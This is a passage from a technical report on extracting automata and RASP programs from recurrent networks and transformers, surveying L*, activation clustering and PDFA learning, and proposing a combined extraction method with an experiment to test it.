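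An RNN with D units of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) hidden states, so it also needs exponentially many bits to represent such a language.

Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all RNNs with unlimited precision. Lin and Barcelo (2025) explain in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that equivalence is decidable for hard-attention transformers that look only at earlier symbols and have no position information, because a program can always construct an equivalent automaton. But the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and under standard assumptions any algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

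If attention averages over all the best-matching positions instead of choosing one, a transformer can recognise strings with more a's than b's. No DFA can do this for every length, because the difference can grow without limit. For a class of these transformers, no algorithm can decide whether a given network accepts at least one string. Lin and Barcelo say it is still unclear how well either model of attention describes the softmax attention of real transformers.

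### Probabilistic automata from restricted language models

A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. L*'s table grows with the size of this alphabet, so restricting the model to a few symbols makes L* practical.

In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) learned probabilistic DFAs in this way from GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The restriction gives forbidden symbols a probability of zero. The learner is designed to handle these zeros and leaves zero-probability transitions out of the automaton, so the automaton has no states for text that the model can't generate.

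The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, complicates this further. A symbol in the small alphabet may consist of several tokens, and the same text may be cut up in several ways. The experimenter therefore has to decide how to combine the token probabilities into a probability for the symbol.

The resulting automaton describes only the restricted model. Suppose GPT-2 gives the token "0" a probability of 0.02, "1" a probability of 0.01, and all other text a probability of 0.97. Restricted to these two symbols, it produces "0" two-thirds of the time. The automaton records this ratio but not the 0.97 probability that the unrestricted model would have produced something else.

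In weighted L*, the grouping of prefixes depends on arbitrary choices because closeness within a tolerance is not transitive. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024), from the same group, avoids this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Two prefixes belong together if, after every continuation, each symbol's two probabilities fall into the same interval. This gives exactly one grouping, and if the number of groups is finite, the learner stops and returns the correct automaton for that grouping.

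They also show that a learner grouping prefixes within a tolerance may never finish, even when one state is enough to approximate the model. Suppose a model has one symbol, a, and the probability of another a is 0.4 after prefixes of some lengths and 0.6 after all others, with growing gaps between the lengths in the first set. A one-state automaton that always predicts 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1. But infinitely many prefixes differ from one another by 0.2 after some continuation, so with a tolerance of 0.15 the learner would need a separate state for each of them.

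Intervals avoid this mismatch but have arbitrary boundaries, like the grids that Omlin and Giles used on hidden states. Carrasco and colleagues also allow other groupings, for example by which symbols rank highest.

Some models output only the probability of a complete string. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) adapts L#, a relative of L*, to such models. The adapted algorithm computes next-symbol probabilities from the string probabilities.

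### Clustering the activations of large models

Clustering has scaled to larger models than L* has, but it no longer produces an automaton that reads text. *LUNA* (2023) builds state models of Llama-7b, a language model with about seven billion parameters and 32 layers. Each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, for a total of 131,072. The method compresses these numbers and then groups the results with a grid, k-means or a Gaussian mixture, which fits bell-shaped clusters to the data.

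*PoLLMgraph* (2024) uses similar steps to detect hallucinations in a language model's output. It keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most, then groups the activations into states using either a grid, which can again cause a state explosion, or a Gaussian mixture.

These methods then count how often one cluster follows another, without recording which token caused the move, to produce a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model. *ReGA* (2025), which uses such a chain to recognise unsafe inputs, explains that a language model's vocabulary is too large for a separate transition table for each token. With 40 clusters and Llama's 32,000 tokens, a WFA would have 51.2 million weights, whereas a Markov chain has 1,600.

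Because the chain omits the tokens, it can't process a text on its own. It gives the probability of the next cluster, but finding which cluster a particular token leads to requires the language model's activations. The chain can therefore be used to monitor the model, for example by flagging unusual or unsafe paths, but not to replace it. Equivalence queries don't apply either, because the chain doesn't accept or reject strings.

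Good monitoring results also don't show that the clusters are states of the model's computation. The Markovian Circuit Tracing tests checked clusters against known states, and X notes that the benchmark doesn't cover recovering named states without labels for them.

### Programs instead of automata

An automaton may also be the wrong way to describe what a transformer does. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts short programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. One operation selects positions, another averages information over them, and a third transforms each position separately.

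They trained small GPT-2-style transformers with up to four layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers. The method first translates the whole transformer into a program, then removes every part that hardly affects the output. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a four-layer transformer became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which the second step reduced to three. A one-layer transformer for the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program, which calculates each symbol's share of the string and outputs the symbol with the largest share. No finite automaton can do this for strings of every length, just as none can recognize all strings with more a's than b's.

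Automata are also poorly suited to copying strings that have no repeated symbols. The extracted program labels each position with the symbol before it. To continue the copy, it finds the position whose label matches the current symbol and outputs the symbol there. An automaton would have to store the whole string in its state, which takes about 4 × 10²¹ states for strings of ten different numbers between 1 and 150.

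Even for a language with a small DFA, the transformer may use a different algorithm. For balanced brackets with a depth of at most four, the extracted program counts the opening and closing brackets so far instead of tracking the depth step by step. It allows another opening bracket if the difference is below four, a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing ones, and the end of the string if the counts are equal.

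The definition of acceptance determines what L* would learn from this program. If a string is accepted only when the program allows every symbol in turn, the accepted language is the intended one, and a six-state DFA recognises it. If only the last prediction matters, the program accepts every string with equal numbers of both brackets, including )(. That language is not regular, so the hypotheses from L* would keep growing, even though the program has only four lines. Huang and colleagues trained only on valid strings. Adriaensen and Maene found that transformers trained this way do not learn the dead state.

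Programs are not always the better target. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers remained accurate on the longer strings for 14 of 17 formal languages, but the method successfully extracted a program for only nine of those 14. Extraction counts as successful if the program's predictions match the transformer's at every position on at least 90% of the inputs.

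Tomita 4 was one of the five failures, although the transformer classified the long strings perfectly and the correct DFA has only four states. The translation replaces layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to its own contents, with a fixed linear operation. In these five transformers, that replacement changed the behaviour too much.

The method also failed on all three formal languages where the transformer did not generalise to longer strings. This resembles van Rossem and Saxe's finding that an RNN could fit its training data perfectly without forming a small automaton.

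Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to large language models, and they doubt that a simple program could describe an entire model, because the training data are too varied. They think such models may contain small programs for particular tasks. Induction heads, which other researchers have found in real language models, work much like the copying program.

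## Designing a combined method for larger networks

L* can correct its mistakes but is too slow for a vocabulary of thousands of words, while clustering can handle the vocabulary but not correct its mistakes. Weiss and colleagues showed that L* and a partition of the hidden states can work together, but only on alphabets of a few dozen characters. The design below extends the idea to larger vocabularies. It suits recurrent networks that classify text, because it needs a hidden state after every word. Most of its steps have been tried separately, but the full sequence is a proposal.

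| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the network on real data and cluster its hidden states | Tested on vocabularies of over 17,000 words |
| 2. Read off a first automaton and minimise it | Tested on small alphabets |
| 3. Group the words into classes | Tested on strips of images, proposed here for words |
| 4. Start L*'s table with strings and suffixes from the first automaton | Tested on software, proposed here for networks |
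| 5. Search for strings on which the network and L*'s hypothesis disagree | Tested on small alphabets |
| 6. Split a cluster only when the network confirms that two of its strings behave differently | Tested, but not with k-means clusters as the starting point |
| 7. Stop when the hypothesis passes a sampling test on a stated distribution | Tested on small alphabets |

### Starting L* from the clusters

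From the first automaton, L* can take an access string that leads to each state and a set of separating suffixes that tell the states apart. L* then fills in every cell of the table by querying the network. The clusters therefore affect only which strings L* tries, so a bad clustering can waste queries but cannot add a false state.

Tomita's grammar 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, shows how this repairs a clustering mistake. Suppose the clustering found states A to D and a second copy of A, from which 0 wrongly leads back to A. Minimisation keeps both copies, so the first automaton has five states. Its access strings are ε, 1, 0, 00 and 000, and its separating suffixes are ε, 0, 00 and 000. When L* fills in the table by querying the network, the rows for ε and 1 are identical, so L* treats them as one state. The first hypothesis is then the correct four-state DFA. Without the seeds, L*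 began with an automaton that accepts everything and needed the counterexample 000 to progress.

The program should fill in the rows for the access strings first and drop strings with duplicate rows before it adds any one-symbol extensions. With 200 access strings and 20 suffixes, filling in these rows takes 4,000 queries. If only 50 rows are distinct and the alphabet has 50 symbols, dropping the other 150 strings saves 150,000 queries.

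The evidence that seeding saves queries comes from software. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning*, altered six models of communication protocols in 14 ways and learned each altered version with the original as a guide. They compared L#, a relative of L*, with two versions that use the guide. One only tries the guide's access strings with its separating suffixes. The other also compares states by their outputs and reuses the guide's suffixes wherever a state looks similar, whichever string led there. The table shows how many million input symbols each learner sent, added up over all models and 30 repetitions:

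| Alteration | No guide | Seeds only | Seeds and state matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 5 | 73.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Number 1 | 101.7 | 101.7 | 1.2 |
| Number 9 | 313.9 | 306.1 | 141.1 |
| All 14 | 1,136 | 541 | 228 |

Seeds alone save little when the two machines reach similar states by different strings. Clusters reduce this problem because they come from the network itself. For each state, the program can choose the shortest recorded string whose hidden state lies in the right cluster, instead of following the first automaton's transitions, which may be wrong. When L* finds a new access string, the program can look up the cluster of its hidden state and try that cluster's suffixes first.

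### Grouping 10,000 words into 50 classes

Even with good seeds, L* needs a row for every combination of state and word. Grouping the words shrinks the table. These are the figures for 50 states, 20 suffixes and a network that takes a millisecond per string:

| | 10,000 separate words | 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 500,001 | 2,501 |
| Cells | about 10 million | about 50,000 |
| Time to fill the table | 2.8 hours | 50 seconds |
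| Transitions in the DFA | 500,000 | 2,500 |

L* then runs on the classes, using one fixed word to represent each class in every query. Each query therefore has a single right answer, unlike with Xu et al.'s randomly chosen strips.

Two words may share a class only if they are interchangeable for the network. In *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, Fica and Otop (2025) prove that this holds exactly when both words lead to the same next state from each state of the smallest DFA. Words with similar meanings may not be interchangeable, as Wei and colleagues' pair "exercise" and "sports" shows.

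Grouping words by how they move the network between clusters is a better starting point than grouping them by meaning. The program can take one hidden state from each of 50 clusters, feed it every word, and record which cluster the next state falls in. This gives every word, even one that is rare in the data, a profile of 50 entries. Words with nearly the same profile form a class. The procedure takes 500,000 single steps of the network, about as much computation as 50,000 ten-word queries. But a profile can mislead if a cluster contains states that behave differently, so the classes need a separate check.

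A complete check would cancel the savings. Comparing one word with its representative for all 50 access strings and 20 suffixes takes 1,000 queries, so 10,000 words would take ten million, as many as the original table. Testing each word in 30 random combinations of access string and suffix instead takes 300,000 queries, because the table already contains the representative's answers. Including the queries for the table, the total is 350,000, about a twenty-ninth of the original number. However, a word that differs from its representative in a tenth of the combinations still passes with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. New states also require new checks, because two words can be interchangeable in all the known states and differ in a new one.

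### Correcting the classes during learning

Fica and Otop's learner takes such groupings from the user as facts. On a small arithmetic language with eight symbols, specifying that two pairs of symbols were interchangeable cut the number of membership queries from 201 to 115. They warn that wrong advice can prevent the learner from finding the target language. Classes based on clusters are only guesses, so the program must be able to change them.

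When the network and the hypothesis classify a text differently, the program replaces the words one at a time with their representatives. The hypothesis's output stays the same because it depends only on the words' classes. If the network's output also stays the same, the final string of representatives is an ordinary counterexample for L*. If the network's output changes, the word just replaced and its representative are not interchangeable, and the class has to be split. An average class has 200 words, so testing all of them in the same position takes about 200 queries and shows which ones belong with the misplaced word.

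Splitting the class everywhere may be unnecessary, since the words may differ in only one state. Mens and Maler (2015), in *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets*, adapted L* to group symbols separately for each state. Each state starts with a single group, and the learner queries only one symbol from it. A counterexample can then split a group without adding a state. In one example with four states and five symbols, an ordinary DFA has 20 transitions and their automaton has nine. The learner used about 30 queries, compared with 80 for L*. A single grouping for all states could merge at most one pair of symbols here, because one state needs four groups.

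Their algorithm does not apply directly to words. It assumes that the symbols have an order, that each group is an interval, and that every counterexample is the shortest possible and comes first in that order. Words have no useful order, and a search on a neural network rarely finds the shortest counterexample. Testing the members of the class, as above, would replace these assumptions.

Grouping also changes what the guarantees cover. The DFA still never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. But L* has queried only strings of representatives, so its table contains no evidence about the other 9,950 words. Those words are tested only if the final sampling test draws real texts, and its error rate then includes mistakes in the grouping. If the test draws strings of representatives instead, the guarantee does not apply to ordinary text.

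### Searching with clusters and classes

The search can follow the method of Weiss and colleagues, with the k-means clusters replacing their initial split into 1,024 boxes. Each clustering conflict again either gives L* a counterexample or splits a cluster. With 100 clusters and 50 word classes, one complete comparison takes 5,000 steps of the network, whereas using 10,000 separate words would take a million.

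Guided tests should run alongside this comparison, but many of them may be wasted on strings that the network has already permanently rejected. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* shortens such tests for systems in which every error is final. In a toy version of a security protocol, one test replaces seven if the learner is given in advance the inputs that cause errors. Errors in a trained network are not guaranteed to be final, since the network may reject a forbidden string but accept a longer one that begins with it.

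To handle unreliable knowledge, the learner in the same paper switches between two sets of tests, favours the set that has found more counterexamples, and stops only when it has finished both. An extraction program could switch in the same way between tests that end at the hypothesis's dead state and tests that continue beyond it.

### Lattice automata for inputs that are not words

Some networks read vectors of measurements, so there is no list of symbols to group. Slimi and colleagues designed their lattice automata for such inputs. These automata use abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces a complicated set of values with an over-approximation, which is a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain the original.

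In an example from Slimi and colleagues, four recorded sequences begin with the numbers 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3. All four are in the class of non-negative numbers, so they share one transition, labelled with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. The transition also accepts 2.0, which never occurred, but not 5, although merging states later may widen the interval. Each state also has a box, with one interval per coordinate, that contains all the hidden states recorded there. The program merges two states if they have the same verdict and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction.

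Because the method learns only from recorded runs, the automaton can wrongly accept other sequences if the boxes are too wide, or wrongly reject them if the sample is too small. Slimi and colleagues found neither error in their tests, which used only the Tomita grammars and their decimal versions. Another proposal for the combined design is to use a lattice automaton as the first automaton, then have L* query one representative input from each class.

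The method also assumes that no two recorded sequences pass through the same classes and receive different verdicts. A program can check this assumption from the recorded runs alone, so the check could reveal bad word classes without any queries. It would be weak for text, though. With 50 classes, there are about 10¹⁷ possible class sequences for a ten-word headline, so two headlines hardly ever share one. The check would effectively cover only the first few words.

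### One small automaton per output

A network with several outputs can need a very large automaton even if each output is simple. Suppose a network flags comments separately as insults, threats and spam, and ten states are enough for each flag. One automaton for all three may need up to 1,000 states, while three separate ones need 30 in total.

Moerman (2017), in *Learning Product Automata*, tested this on machines whose output is a row of bits. The method runs one learner for each output and combines their hypotheses into a product, which runs all of them side by side. Each counterexample goes only to the learners whose output it proves wrong. The comparison is with TTT, an efficient relative of L*, learning the whole machine at once:

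| Machine | States | Membership queries, separate learners | Membership queries, one learner | All inputs sent, separate learners | All inputs sent, one learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit register | 2,048 | 3,289 | 34,024 | 41,732 | 651,678 |
| Circuit "mark1" | 202 | 13,027 | 15,192 | 117,735 | 252,874 |
| Circuit "keyb" | 41 | 12,464 | 6,024 | 153,809 | 265,805 |

The register stores eight bits and has a head that moves left or right and flips the bit below it. An automaton that predicts one bit needs to track only that bit and the head's position, which takes 16 states. The eight automata, one for each bit, have 128 states in total.

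The method saves queries only if the outputs are nearly independent. If they depend on the same information, each learner has to discover it separately, so with two outputs the number of queries can double. The number of queries roughly doubled for "keyb", although the total number of inputs still fell because the equivalence tests needed fewer.

A network that assigns each headline to one of seven topics is a poor candidate for compositional extraction, since evidence for one topic counts against the others. However, if the product automaton can reach a state labelled with two topics, the string leading there is a counterexample for at least one learner, and the program can find it without testing the network at random.

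During learning, the product can also be much larger than the final automaton. For "mark1", one hypothesis had 58,128 reachable states. In the combined design, the program should therefore compare each small automaton with the clusters separately and use the product only in the final sampling test, where its size does not matter.

### A poor first clustering

Bad clusters can misdirect the search. In alteration 9, only part of the altered machine resembled the guide. Two older learners that rely on a guide needed about 375 million inputs, while L* needed 294 million without one. State matching needed 141 million, but it still matched some states wrongly. A stricter version, which required the outputs to agree completely, needed 37 million.

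Two signs of a bad clustering are that most access strings produce duplicate rows and that tests chosen without the clusters find most of the counterexamples. The program should therefore reserve a fixed share of its tests, perhaps half, for strings chosen without the clusters. If those tests find counterexamples more often than the others, the program can cluster again with a larger k.

The combined method could also use several clusterings at once. Kruger and colleagues found that giving the learner a second guide, which resembled the other part of the machine, reduced the number of inputs needed for alteration 9 from 141 million to 35 million. Clusterings with different values of k could serve as guides in the same way, though they may all make the same mistakes.

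A clustering that is too coarse can also end the search too early. When this happens, Weiss and colleagues suggest starting again with a finer first split.

### Splits that never end

If the network counts or tracks nesting, no finite number of clusters is enough. The counterexamples then follow a pattern, such as brackets nested one level deeper each time. If the network has failed to learn its task, the counterexamples look irregular, but the DFA can grow just as fast. In both cases, the number of states keeps rising while the disagreement rate hardly falls.

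The program can detect this by measuring every hypothesis on the same 3,000 real texts. If the DFA grows from 100 to 200 states and the disagreement rate falls only from 2.1% to 2.0%, further splitting is hardly worth the time. The program should stop at a limit chosen in advance, keep the hypothesis with the lowest rate, and measure it again on new texts, because the old ones helped to select it. It can then report an error rate for that hypothesis, but not that the hypothesis passed a test.

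If the counterexamples follow a pattern, a different kind of model may help. For example, a tree automaton can describe brackets nested to any depth with a few states. Alternatively, the user can limit the claim to a maximum depth and sample only strings up to that depth.

### Rare words that the sampling test misses

A single final test with ε = δ = 0.01 draws 461 strings. If these are ten-word headlines, they contain 4,610 words, so they would leave more than half of a 10,000-word vocabulary untested even if no word were repeated. A word that makes up one in 100,000 words of the data has about a 4.5% chance of appearing in the test, so the automaton could assign it to the wrong class and still pass.

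The program can detect this by counting how many different words, classes and accepted strings the sample contains. New counterexamples that the guided search finds after the test has passed are also a warning sign.

The remedy is to test the groups that matter separately, such as accepted texts, rejected texts, texts with rare words and unusually long texts. With four groups, keeping the same overall confidence requires δ = 0.0025 and 600 strings per test, or 2,400 strings in total. Each group then has its own 1% error limit, whereas a single test could miss a high error rate in a small group. Each limit still covers only texts drawn from that group's stated source.

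### An experiment to test the combination

A fair test needs a large vocabulary whose correct classes are known. The experimenter could take random DFAs with ten states and ten symbols and give every symbol 1,000 interchangeable spellings, which makes 10,000 words. In a second version, 2% of the words would behave like a different symbol in one state only, to test whether the program can correct its classes. The news headlines would add a realistic task. Some networks should be well trained and others stopped early, with at least ten random seeds for each setting.

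Every method should have the same limit on the number of words the network processes, including those used to record hidden states, build classes and run equivalence tests. The method that uses only clustering should use its whole limit on recorded texts, because passive methods need more data. For example, *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* cites an earlier finding that passive learning needs a much larger set of random inputs than active learning to cover the same behaviour.

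Comparing the complete method only with its two parts would not show where a gain came from, so the experiment needs these versions:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Clustering alone | The first part by itself |
| L* alone, with guided tests | The second part by itself |
| L* with word classes but no seeds | Shows what grouping contributes |
| Complete method with hidden states shuffled before clustering | Shows whether the clusters matter or any larger starting table would do |
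| Complete method | The proposal |

*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) would make part of this easier. It adds state merging to AALpy, an open-source library for L* and similar algorithms, so the same software can run both active and passive learners. The experimenter would still need to add hidden-state clustering.

The main measure should be disagreement with the network, both on new texts from the original source and on unusual texts, such as long ones or ones full of rare words. The combined method beats its parts if it disagrees less than either of them on both kinds of text, with the same budget and across most seeds. If it disagrees less only on ordinary texts, L* has added little to the clustering. The clusters have added nothing to L* if the version with shuffled hidden states does equally well.
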